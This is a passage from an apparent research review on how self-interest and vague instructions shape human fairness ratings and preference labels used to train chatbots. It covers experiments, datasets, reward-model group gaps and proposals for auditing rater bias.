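It is harder to rule out that participants rated the algorithm tactically. They believed the platform was only experimenting with it, so those who had just failed could hope that a bad rating would help to stop it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the ratings were sincere, as the bonus for accurate predictions did in the motorcycle case. Their experiment is strong evidence that having a stake changes people's fairness ratings, but weaker evidence that people believed the ratings they gave.

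Women reacted more strongly to failing than men did. People without a bachelor's degree also reacted more strongly than people with a higher degree, whose ratings barely changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that education can help people think beyond their own interest. However, only 70 participants had a higher degree, and the analysis tested 22 differences between groups, of which about one would look significant by chance. These results therefore don't establish that highly educated raters are immune to self-serving bias.

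### Later studies of favourable outcomes

Later work mostly supports the pattern, though with less control over the outcome. *For me or against me?* reports five studies of how people react when an AI or a human makes a decision for or against them. It concludes that people's views of whether algorithms are fair shift with cues such as the outcome.

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied the question in 39 real courses at a German university, where students were about to receive topics for presentations or projects. The students entered their preferences online. In some courses the lecturer said that an AI would allocate the topics, and in others that he or she would do it personally. The same simple matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course, and the lecturers who claimed to be choosing paused for two or three minutes to make the claim believable.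 Some lecturers also told students that the process was fair.

The 329 students in the analysis rated the topic allocation about equally fair whether they thought an AI or a lecturer had made it. The data were about five times more likely if this belief made no difference than if it did. Calling the process fair didn't raise the ratings either. But students who considered their own topic favourable gave much higher fairness ratings, and the statistical evidence for this link was extremely strong.

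The students had a real stake this time, but the researchers did not assign good and bad topics at random. They asked students afterwards how favourable the allocation had been for them. A student who disliked the process might have called a decent topic unfavourable, so opinions of the process could have affected ratings of the outcome as well as the reverse. Students who reported favourable outcomes also gave higher ratings for how they had been treated personally, which has little to do with the topic they received, so pleased students may rate everything higher.

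People can also judge a decision more favorably when it turns out well, even if they gain nothing from it. In *Artificial fairness?*, participants judged a police officer's decision less biased if it succeeded, in both the algorithm and the human versions of the story. This could explain some of the effect in the Mechanical Turk experiment. A third group of workers who watched a stranger pass or fail would have helped separate a preference for good outcomes from self-interest.

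Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, studied how the size of a person's share affects their judgment. Their 150 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. They accepted shares worth at least a quarter of the total 85% of the time and shares one item short of a quarter 78% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. They accepted the smallest shares much less often. They showed no clear sign of finding half or more of the treasure less acceptable than a quarter, even though that left half or less for the other three pirates.

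The researchers avoided asking whether a share was fair, because people might understand the word differently. They asked some participants whether their share was acceptable, and others whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. The first group seemed more content with their shares. The second group's swaps were mostly selfish, benefiting them at another pirate's expense, but they made fewer of these when they could see how much the others valued the treasure.

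That last result is the most useful for preference labels. Raters might favour themselves less if a comparison showed how each proposal would affect the other side. But the treasure was imaginary and participants earned a fixed dollar whatever they answered, so they lost no money by showing restraint.

### Algorithms that favour a whole group

Raters more often belong to a group with a stake in the outcome than face a decision about themselves. *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* (Utz, 2024) tested whether people are more lenient towards an algorithm that favours their own group. Participants imagined applying to a bank for a large loan, and read how often its algorithm wrongly gave loans to men and women who could not repay them. In one version, the rates for men and women were almost equal. In the other, the rate was higher for men, at 10.8% compared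 with 6.2% for women in the first experiment and 12.8% compared with 4.2% in the second. Utz expected women to object to the second version more than men would.

The table gives the average agreement with the statement that the algorithm disadvantages certain groups, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment and algorithm | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First, nearly equal rates | 4.49 | 5.00 |
| First, favouring men | 5.20 | 5.06 |
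| Second, nearly equal rates | 4.20 | 4.65 |
| Second, favouring men | 5.24 | 5.28 |

Men and women agreed about the algorithm that favoured men and disagreed about the other one. Inattention might explain the agreement in the first experiment, where fewer than half of those who saw the algorithm favouring men could say afterwards whom it favoured. In the second, about three-quarters could, and among them men's and women's average ratings were practically identical. The first experiment also included an algorithm that favoured married people. Single participants rated it somewhat more discriminatory than married ones did, but the difference could be due to chance.

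Wang and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Men and women lowered their ratings of the algorithm by about the same amount when its error rates were unequal, even though the inequality favoured men.

A point from Utz may explain why a personal failure matters so much and a group disadvantage so little. People can defend both equal shares and shares by performance as fair, so they can easily justify whichever pays them more, but discrimination against a group is hard to defend on any principle. In the model of reading choice, the criterion would be hard to stretch in that case. The question was also fairly precise, since "This algorithm disadvantages certain groups" leaves less room for interpretation than "the process described is fair".

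Utz also asked a vaguer question, whether it was appropriate for the algorithm to make such decisions, and men were not clearly more lenient on that either, so vagueness does not clearly explain the difference. She suggests that the bias may be subtle, because men recognised the discrimination without finding the algorithm much less acceptable. Her second experiment provides little support for this. Among participants who had understood which group the algorithm favoured, men's acceptance was 0.64 points lower for the biased algorithm than for the unbiased one, and women's was only 0.26 points lower. A simpler explanation for the weak results is that the participants were not really applying for a loan.

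The women's suspicion of the nearly equal algorithm may come from experience with other decisions. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026) finds that members of legally protected groups react more negatively when an algorithm seems to sort people into social categories as humans do. Someone who has been treated this way before may doubt a table showing equal error rates. The women would then differ from others in what they expect of algorithms, without necessarily wanting to gain from this one.

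### What a group difference can mean

Surveys find further differences between groups, but these are harder to interpret because nobody assigns people to groups at random. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans about an algorithm that helps judges decide on bail. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of eight facts about a defendant, such as the current charge, the number of juvenile offences or race.

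Politics mattered most. Each step towards the conservative end of a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative went with a fairness rating about 0.24 points higher, or a gap of roughly one point on the seven-point scale between the two ends. Liberals and conservatives still ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, and both rated the current charge as fairer to use than race, but conservatives gave higher ratings overall. A liberal and a conservative could therefore give identical preference labels but quite different scores.

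Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had also expected people's own age, race and gender to affect how they judged the use of those attributes, but the data did not support this. One weak result went against self-interest. White respondents considered it less fair to use juvenile felonies than other respondents did, although police in the United States arrest young people of colour far more often. The researchers suggest that white respondents may have known about this disparity and wanted to give a socially acceptable answer.

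Ratings differed by personal experience in one case. Respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than those who had not. Self-interest might explain this if many attendees had been defendants or had come to support a relative. But they may also have learned at the hearing how such records are used, or attended because they already cared about the justice system. The survey recorded only whether respondents had attended, so it can't distinguish these explanations, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explicitly claim only a correlation.

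Pierson's 2017 work on university students raises the same difficulty. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that she found women less likely than men to favour using gender in a system that recommends courses. Women who expected the system to steer them away from engineering, for example, would have an interest in leaving gender out. They might also give the same answer because they know more about such steering or object to it on principle.

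Two of Pierson's other findings, summarised by Wang and colleagues, make self-interest a less obvious explanation for group differences in general. Men were more likely than women to prefer accuracy over smaller racial disparities in a system that predicts crime, although neither sex has a clear stake in that choice. After an hour's lecture and discussion about algorithmic fairness, more students than before supported using algorithms instead of judges. If an hour of teaching can change people's views, groups may differ simply because they have different information.

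The same problem would arise if a survey found that people who work long hours choose pay by hours more often than high-output workers do. Those who work long hours may be favouring themselves, but they may also know better how exhausting a long week is, or have taken the job because they already believed that effort deserves pay. A researcher can't tell which without something like a role swap. The same caution applies when groups of raters give different labels for training language models.

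### Letting the AI share the blame

The random result on Mechanical Turk changed how people judged an algorithm. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2023) studied how people judge a person who acted with an AI, and whether they are more lenient when judging themselves. In three experiments, 1,259 Americans rated imagined behaviour on scales from −50 to 50, where lower numbers meant more blame or more reason to feel bad.

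In the first experiment, the owner of a self-driving car had chosen an "Assertive" driving mode, and the car hit a pedestrian. Participants rated themselves −32.6 on average and a stranger called Alex −36.0. The difference is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the reported tests appear to treat each person's several answers as independent, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. Participants also attributed somewhat more of a mind to the car when they imagined owning it themselves, as if to give it more of the responsibility.

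The second experiment resembles the bonus dispute more closely. Someone has $10 to divide with an anonymous partner, consults an AI adviser called Delphi, and keeps $8.

| What Delphi said about keeping $8 | Rating of oneself | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|
| It is ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| It is unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

When the AI Delphi approved of the division, participants excused themselves more than someone else. When Delphi called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly, which Dong and Bocian had not expected. Delphi's approval seems to have given participants moral wiggle room, and its disapproval seems to have removed it.

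In the third experiment, participants rated someone of their own sex or the other sex instead of themselves. When Delphi had approved the selfish division, they rated someone of their own sex at −0.5 and someone of the other sex at −7.6. Without an AI, the ratings were −9.9 and −8.6, so participants favoured their own sex only when an AI could share the blame. This was the smallest of the three experiments, with about 70 people in each condition, and being the same sex is a weak form of shared identity.

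All of this concerned imagined acts, and many participants might never have made the choices they were assigned. Still, a rater could face a similar case. Suppose a worker tells a chatbot that he took $720 of the bonus because another AI had called this fair, and the rater must choose between a reply that reassures him and one that criticises him. A rater who identifies with the worker may find the reassuring reply fairer, and the earlier AI's approval would give her a reason for that judgment.

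### Affected people who help to set the rule

Some researchers have deliberately collected judgments from people with a stake in an algorithm, to give them a say in it. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues worked with a nonprofit that takes donated food to organisations that can use it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's employees compared pairs of possible recipients, described by facts such as travel time and the area's poverty. The researchers used these choices to build a model of each participant's views, and the models then voted on where a donation should go.

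This study resembles preference labelling more closely than the rating studies do, since people with real interests made pairwise choices that trained an algorithm. Participants said their models represented their beliefs well, and Lee and colleagues report that the resulting algorithm distributed food better than before. However, the researchers aimed to test a way to share control, not to measure self-serving bias, and every participant judged from their actual role.

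A volunteer may prefer nearby recipients out of self-interest, because she wants shorter drives. She may also know from experience as a volunteer that long trips make volunteers cancel, or believe on principle that the service should deliver as many meals as possible. A few more comparisons could help to tell these motives apart. If a paid driver made the delivery, self-interest and the worry about cancellations would no longer give her a reason to prefer nearby recipients, but the principle still would. If another volunteer made it, only the self-interested reason would disappear.

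*Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021) later separated shift workers' wishes from their views of fairness more directly. Lee and colleagues asked 25 workers and three managers to make comparisons and rankings for a scheduling algorithm, some about the schedule a worker would like and others about how a manager should divide work fairly among several people. The workers' personal preferences varied a great deal, while their views of fairness were more alike.

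The workers' views of fairness varied less than their scheduling preferences, which suggests that many of them applied a principle, or at least a shared norm, rather than simply calling their own preferred schedule fair. But all 25 were workers, and a shared interest against their employer would also have made their answers similar. The fairness questions also concerned other people's shifts, so a worker could be impartial without giving up much. A harder test would ask them to rank rules for deciding who on their own team works next Saturday night.

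## What rating instructions and preference datasets show

Lee and colleagues asked shift workers separately which schedule they wanted and which would be fair. Raters who train chatbots have usually worked from much broader questions, and their instructions show how much room they had to choose a convenient reading of a criterion. The datasets show clear differences between groups of raters and considerable inconsistency within individual raters. Neither the instructions nor the datasets isolate the effect of self-interest, mainly because hardly anyone recorded what the raters stood to gain.

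### The wording of real instructions

In 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each published an account of how they had instructed their raters. Coyne quotes and compares them.

| Developer | What raters judged | Who settled the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (InstructGPT) | whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" | OpenAI's researchers, through written instructions and a chat room for edge cases |
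| Anthropic | helpfulness and harmlessness | mostly the raters, who could interpret the words "as they see fit" |
| DeepMind | whether an output broke a listed rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice" | mostly the people who wrote the rules |

Fairness is not one of these headline criteria. A rater comparing two ways to split the bonus would first have to decide whether an unfair split is unhelpful, harmful or neither, and then decide what makes a split unfair. DeepMind's rules leave less room for interpretation, though some are vaguer than others. Most people can tell whether a reply offers financial advice, but they may disagree about whether it is "threatening", a word used in another rule.

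OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases. Answering questions helps only if raters notice that a case is difficult. A sincere self-serving bias makes the interpretation that benefits the rater seem obvious, so someone who is sure that longer hours deserve more pay has no reason to ask.

Anthropic kept a channel for discussing hard cases, but it did not select raters by how often they agreed with each other or with its researchers. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, but averaging labels from many raters can't remove the effect of an interest that most of them share.

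Developers can also write a list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, for a model to apply in place of human raters. Coyne notes that such principles are usually specific enough to convey some of the designers' own preferences, whereas "avoid harmfulness" conveys hardly any. A list still leaves open what to do when two principles conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model drew one principle at a time when it compared outputs. If one principle favoured effort and another favoured results, the choice between the two bonus splits would depend on which principle was drawn.

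A public document of this kind describes how a model should behave, but raters may be given different instructions for judging. A company that publishes a commitment to even-handedness could give its raters either a detailed rulebook or the single word "fair", and outsiders can't tell which by reading the commitment.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to judge the "quality" of chatbot replies and deliberately did not define the word. Two people judged each of 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset, and the same two also scored each reply separately from 1 to 5.

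When comparing replies directly, two people gave the same answer 59% of the time, counting "no preference" as an answer. A person's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own separate scores 60% of the time. Counting "no preference" as compatible with either choice raises these figures to 81% and 88%. People agreed with themselves only a little more than with each other. The pairs that caused the most disagreement also changed with the format, with an overlap of about a quarter.

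The participants had no stake, and nobody worked from a precise definition of quality, so the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement came from the vague wording. It does show that a single label is weak evidence of which principle a rater holds. Someone who chose the hours split might have scored the output split higher if she had rated the two separately.

### How much discretion a label involves

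Buyl and colleagues call a rater's freedom to decide which output is better "alignment discretion", and they offer a way to measure it. They take a list of principles and ask, for each principle on its own, which of two outputs follows it better. There are three possible results:

- *consensus*, if at least one principle favours an output and none favours the other;
- *conflict*, if two principles favour different outputs;
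- *indifference*, if no principle favours either.

Suppose the list contains "reward effort", "reward results" and "be polite". The first two criteria support different bonus splits, and the third doesn't help choose between them. If one of the replies also insulted the manager, "be polite" would conflict with whichever criterion supported that reply.

They then calculate two figures from the labels. The first, arbitrariness, is the share of consensus cases in which the label goes against the consensus. The second, supremacy, is the share of conflicts between two principles in which the raters side with a given one. If effort and results conflict in 200 pairs and the raters side with effort in 130 of them, effort has a supremacy of 65% over results. From many such percentages, the researchers estimate an overall priority for each principle, much as chess ratings are estimated from game results.

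They applied this to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. The principles were 21 statements from an earlier project to write a constitution with public input, and GPT-4o judged which output each one favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. When the principles agreed, human annotators chose the other output 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, annotators' choices most often matched the principles that reject conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least often matched those on helpfulness, obedience and free speech, but no principle prevailed every time.

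Buyl and colleagues compare the current process to a kangaroo court, which is harsh on the raters because they were not working from these 21 principles. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle favours. Its own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected given that it also judged the principles, but DeepSeek-V3's did so in 15.6% of HH-RLHF cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in 9.3%. Part of the human figure of 28.9% probably reflects how GPT-4o judged the principles. Careless clicking is unlikely to explain all the rest, since raters would have had to choose at random on about 58% of the labels to reach that figure through carelessness alone.

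Arbitrariness is also a poor measure of self-serving bias, because a biased rater can choose the principle that suits her without defying every principle on the list. The bias should appear mainly when principles conflict, since at least one principle then supports either label. Researchers could detect it by calculating the supremacy measure separately for raters who benefit from different principles. For example, if long-hours workers favored effort in 70% of conflicts and high-output workers did so in 45%, the 25-point gap would be consistent with self-interest. Buyl and colleagues could not make this comparison, because they treated all the human labels in a dataset as coming from one rater.

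They also tested whether training passes these priorities on. The reward models they trained on HH-RLHF ranked the principles much as the human labels did, reversing the order of only 14–21% of principle pairs. Chatbots trained with those reward models did not move closer to the human ranking. A Llama model reversed 69% of the pairs before this training and 71% after it, and a Mistral model went from 39% to 44%. The researchers only asked the chatbots to choose between two outputs and did not examine the chatbots' own writing, so they may have missed other effects of the training. Still, a preference that a reward model learns from its raters doesn't automatically reappear in the chatbot's judgments, whatever the theory of amplification predicts for ideal training.

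### When self-interest is an error

A self-interested label is a mistake only if the developer wanted something else from the rater. Whether it counts as one depends on which of Coyne's three models of the rater's role applies, although he doesn't discuss self-interest.

Under the extension model, a rater should answer as the designers would. A question such as "Which best fits company policy?" suits this role. If the designers would split the bonus by output, a label favoring a split by hours is wrong, however good the rater's argument, and they may overrule her. They can detect such errors by comparing her labels with their own on a sample of cases. This comparison won't detect bias from a stake that the designers share, because a rater who faithfully reproduces their self-serving reading will match their labels.

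Under the evidence model, a rater helps the designers find something out. If the aim is to learn a fact, such as whether a policy would harm people, a rater with a stake in the answer is less reliable. But excluding her can lose useful information. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given position can often foresee harms that outsiders miss.

Ratings can also be evidence of what a community believes. If a developer asks raters whether most people would find a split fair, a rater who reports her own side's view has answered the wrong question. But if the developer asks raters for their own opinions, her self-interested opinion is accurate data about one member of the community, and it misleads only if people like her are overrepresented in the pool.

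The authority model permits the most self-interest. Raters help decide what the system should do, and their judgments count because of whom they represent. They are like voters, who often favour policies that benefit them, and few people would call such a vote a measurement error. But Coyne gives this authority only to a random or representative pool of raters, not to a lone rater, and only if the designers accept the pool's decisions. Coyne also requires that a judgment about harm be a reasonable view of harm. By analogy, a rater may choose among defensible readings of fairness but can't define fairness as whatever benefits her most.

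Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and the losers of one vote can win another. In a pool where 70% of raters work long hours, the high-output workers would lose every vote about hours and output. One philosopher he cites compares political representatives to a jury. If raters are compared to a jury too, self-interest becomes a reason to exclude them, since a court excuses jurors who stand to gain from the result.

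For questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles it, Coyne recommends either extension or authority. If the fair split of the bonus is such a question, a developer should either tell raters to apply the company's view (extension) or recruit a representative pool and accept what it decides (authority). The instruction "Choose the fairer answer" specifies neither approach, so some raters will guess what the company wants, others will use their own sense of fairness, and others will try to speak for the public. Coyne calls this mixture "fragmentation" and thinks it may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

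InstructGPT's rater selection shows how easily the roles mix. OpenAI preferred raters who agreed with its researchers, using 75% agreement as a soft threshold, which fits the extension role. It also asked raters how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which treats them as witnesses with their own knowledge. Coyne warns that a developer may publicly credit its raters' independent judgment while keeping most of the control, so that responsibility for harm seems to shift to people who never had the power to prevent it.

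### Fairness judgments by different groups

Large studies of fairness labels have compared demographic groups rather than people with different stakes. Agis Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, recruited 1,000 people through Mechanical Turk and Prolific and asked each to judge 20 pairs of online comments, many of them toxic. The comments in a pair were similar in meaning but referred to different groups, such as men and women. The researchers chose 1,500 pairs from a larger set, picking those on which earlier raters had disagreed most.

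Raters said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. If they said it wouldn't be, they could say which deletion would be more justifiable, or that deleting either one alone would be acceptable. They also predicted the average American's answer. The table compares groups by their odds of accepting different treatment for the two comments, so a value below 1 means the group accepted it less often.

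| Raters | Compared with | Own opinion | Predicted average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over | under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (could be chance) | 1.13 |
| High school education | bachelor's degree or higher | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQ+ | not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 (could be chance) | 1.25 |

(The article's text describes the age difference in personal opinions the other way round, but its table and its definition of the labels imply the direction given here.)

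These differences are real but modest. If 40 in 100 graduates accepted different treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean about 35 in 100 people with a high school education did. The topic mattered at least as much, since raters' odds of accepting different treatment were 0.68 times as high when the comments concerned gender rather than race. Men and women did not differ detectably.

Self-interest doesn't obviously explain the pattern, since it is hard to see what independents would gain from being stricter about equal treatment than Democrats. Republicans were, if anything, less strict than Democrats. People may differ because they have different views on free speech, have met more abuse online, or understand "unfair" differently. Some may have found the four answers confusing. Because the researchers selected contentious pairs, the differences may also be larger than they would be for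 ordinary comments.

A more direct test would check whether women think it more justifiable to delete a comment attacking women than a matching comment attacking men, and whether men think the reverse. The raters' answers contain this information, but the main analysis merged the three answers that accepted different treatment, because relatively few people had chosen them, and so lost the direction of the preference. Agis Lerner and colleagues published the data along with raters' gender and race, so another team could run this test for those two attributes. A positive result might not show self-serving bias, because raters may recognise insults to their own group that others miss. The paper cites earlier work in which raters were more sensitive to toxic comments about their own minority group.

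When raters were asked for the average American's view, their answers usually matched their own views. The match rate ranged from 73% among LGBTQ+ raters to 90% among people over 67. A developer who wants to know what the public believes may therefore get answers that reflect, to a large extent, the raters' own opinions.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each group's predictions about the average American. The models did not consistently predict best for the group whose labels trained them. A model trained on non-white raters' labels scored 55.6% for non-white raters and 58.1% for white raters, where guessing would score 50%. Differences in the amount of data and in how much raters within each group disagreed may explain this. Raters' own opinions might also have produced a clearer pattern than their predictions about other people.

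### Group differences in reward models

A reward model can agree with some groups of users more than others. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine public reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from many countries talked to chatbots, scored the replies and answered questions about themselves. For each pair of replies, the researchers checked whether the reward model gave the participant's preferred reply the higher score, then compared agreement rates across groups defined by nine attributes.

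The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement was widest for religion, at 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the reward model. It was 3 to 8 points for location and 1 to 6 for gender. Comparing only the highest and lowest groups exaggerates differences when an attribute has many small groups, as religion does. One model's 10-point gap between religions could have been due to chance, whereas another's 7-point gap between locations almost certainly was not.

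Li and colleagues suspect that companies recruit raters unevenly, partly because some regions combine good English with low wages. Two reward models built on the same Mistral model had religion gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points and English-proficiency gaps of 11.1 and 6.6 points, which supports the idea that training data matter. But the researchers had no records of who labelled the data, so the link to recruitment is a guess.

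A reward model could match some groups' choices less often for reasons other than raters favouring themselves. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so one group may have asked about more contested subjects or received replies that were harder to tell apart. Groups also said they valued different things. Black participants, for example, gave more weight to creativity, diversity and personalisation, so a reward model that mainly rewards factual accuracy would match their choices less often even if the raters whose labels trained it had all been impartial.

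In another test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group might, then scored the answers with reward models. Answers written from a non-religious perspective scored higher on average (−6.33) than those written from a Muslim (−7.08) or Buddhist (−7.23) perspective. However, GPT-4o's imitation of a Buddhist may be a stereotype, and the reward models may have penalised its style rather than the view.

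The researchers narrowed such gaps by retraining a reward model to give similar scores to answers from different groups. With one small model, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points, but the model's score on a standard test of chat quality also fell, from 94.4 to 88.8. Their method doesn't use information about what caused a gap, so it treats self-serving labels, uneven recruitment and honest differences alike.

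PRISM may nevertheless contain cases close to that of worker A, who asks a chatbot about her bonus and rates the reply. Its participants also rated replies to their own questions, and anyone who asked about their own rent, wages or family dispute had a personal stake in the reply. A researcher would have to read the conversations to find these cases, because the dataset records who the participants were but not what they had to gain.

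### Raters who contradict themselves

Researchers who compare groups of raters assume that each rater has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels reflect no stable preference, especially when the question involves values. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change the answer.

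Two ratings by the same person of nearly the same thing were counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 20% of such pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One PRISM participant gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

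The researchers judged the likely cause of the score differences in 44 exact repeats in PRISM. They attributed 57% to the lack of any real preference, as with the greetings, and 32% to a judgment made up on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, one participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The sample is small, and these causes are the researchers' interpretations of the content.

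In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistency did not mostly cancel out, as random inconsistency would. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Which raters a developer filters out can therefore change what a model learns to refuse.

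These were judgments of harm rather than fairness, and nothing links the flips to self-interest. The raters' demographic, political and psychological characteristics predicted almost none of their inconsistency. The scale may explain part of the pattern, because a person who scores nearly every dangerous prompt between 95 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, so 18.6% overstates the effect of inconsistency. Inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

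Filtering out inconsistent raters could make self-serving bias worse, because a rater who always finds the convenient principle fairer is consistent. Suppose 30 of 100 raters always choose the hours split because it suits them, and the other 70 have no settled view and choose at random. The hours split wins 65% of the labels. If the developer removes everyone who contradicts themselves, its share rises to 100%. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that repeated questions can't detect people who interpret a criterion differently from one another if each person is consistent.

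### What a dataset would have to record

No published study appears to have measured self-serving fairness labels directly in preference data on model outputs. Most public datasets couldn't support one. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets seldom show the same item to the same person twice. Their list of requirements includes repeated items, reworded items, a random order of presentation and information about raters. Detecting self-interest would take some further records:

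| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| An anonymous number for each rater | whether one person's labels follow a principle or a side |
| The rater's stake in the topic | which answer would benefit the rater |
| The exact instruction, with the date of every change | whether a vaguer criterion goes with more bias |
| Mirrored items | whether labels switch when the benefit switches |
| Exact repeats | how much of a switch is ordinary inconsistency |
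| The author of the prompt | whether the rater is judging a reply to their own question |

Mirrored items must change more than the letters A and B, for example by swapping which recognisable group each principle favours. In one version of the bonus dispute, the nurses worked longer and the teachers finished more, and the mirrored version reverses this. A nurse who believes in pay by hours chooses the hours split both times, even though it favours the teachers in the second version, while a nurse who favours her own group switches to the output split.

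Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk provide useful tools for such an audit, although they designed theirs to detect the effects of stress on raters. In their model, *f* is the share of labels that people give under a distorting condition and δ is how far the condition shifts the probability of choosing an answer. If people would otherwise choose that answer with probability *p*₀, its share of all the labels becomes

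*p*₀ + *f*δ

If a stake affects 20% of labels and shifts them by 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47.

They also show why a large workforce may supply less information than it seems to. Raters who share an employer, a region and a schedule tend to give similar labels. With groups of *n* raters and a correlation ρ between labels from the same group, the number of independent labels falls by a factor of

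*D* = 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ

For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, *D* is 20.9, so 1,000 raters who each give one label provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation among raters.

This affects how large an audit has to be. A researcher would need roughly 400 independent labels from each group to reliably detect a 10-point difference between nurses and teachers. If all the nurses worked for some vendors and all the teachers for others, the same correlation would raise that number to more than 8,000. Comparing nurses and teachers within each vendor would avoid most of the increase.

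Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that developers check the records they already hold for changes in labels over a working session, across topics, and around events such as a revised instruction or a new vendor policy. A self-serving bias should appear on questions where the rater has a stake, but not on recipes or code. If a company replaced "fair" with a more definite rule on a known date, the gap between labels from raters on opposing sides should narrow after that date. Other changes made at the same time could also narrow the gap, so a comparison with topics that kept the old instruction would help.

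The pilot that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan examines only the outputs of public models, so it would test whether the proposed measures work, not whether the raters' condition caused anything. Outputs alone also can't show whether raters' stakes caused a preference. A chatbot that favours pay by hours could have learned this from biased raters, unbiased raters, its original training text or another model that judged its outputs. An audit therefore needs to record whether a person or a model supplied each label.

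Recording a rater's stake could increase the bias that the audit is meant to measure. Answering questions about her job and working hours just before she judges a pay dispute, for example, could remind her which side she is on. Collecting the information weeks earlier, or after the last label, would reduce that risk.

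## Instructions that fix the meaning of fairness in advance

Records like these help a developer find self-serving bias after raters have submitted their labels. A developer can also try to prevent the bias by defining "fair" before anyone judges a case. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, but they mostly measured whether raters agreed more, and raters can agree more without being less biased.

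### Committing to criteria before seeing the case

The psychologists Uhlmann and Cohen tested early commitment to hiring criteria in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), which reports three hiring experiments. In one, participants considered applicants for police chief, some streetwise and others with more formal education. Participants treated a credential as more important when the male applicant had it, though they did not see the men and women as having different strengths. For a post in women's studies, participants shifted the standard in favour of women. When participants had to commit to criteria before learning an applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

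"A good police chief" is about as open to interpretation as "a fairer split", and these participants accepted the facts and adjusted the principle, as a self-serving rater does. But they gained nothing from the appointment, so the experiments show favouritism towards a group rather than self-interest.

A rating platform could copy the procedure:

1. Before showing any case, the platform asks the rater to divide 100 points between hours and output, according to how much each should count towards a bonus.
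2. It shows her a case with two proposals, and she picks the fairer one.
3. It calculates the split that her points imply and flags a label that goes against it.
4. She may keep the label, but she has to give a reason.

If she gives 30 points to hours and 70 to output, Worker A should receive 0.3 × $720 + 0.7 × $480 = $552. The output split is $72 away from this and the hours split is $168 away, so a label favoring the hours split would contradict her commitment.

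Committing to a principle stops a rater from switching principles to suit each case, but she can still choose a convenient one at the start. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants could not know in advance which credential the man would have, but a rater who works long hours knows which principle favours her and can give all 100 points to hours. The procedure should work better when raters can't foresee their stake, as when a nurse commits before learning whether the nurses or the teachers worked longer.

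### Imposing a definition or asking for an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of instruction. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own views, so the labels work like a survey. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to apply one belief, set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. They argue that developers who choose neither get labels that are neither a survey of opinions nor a consistent application of one standard.

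Three randomly assigned groups of 20 people judged the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and one with only a short definition.

| Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
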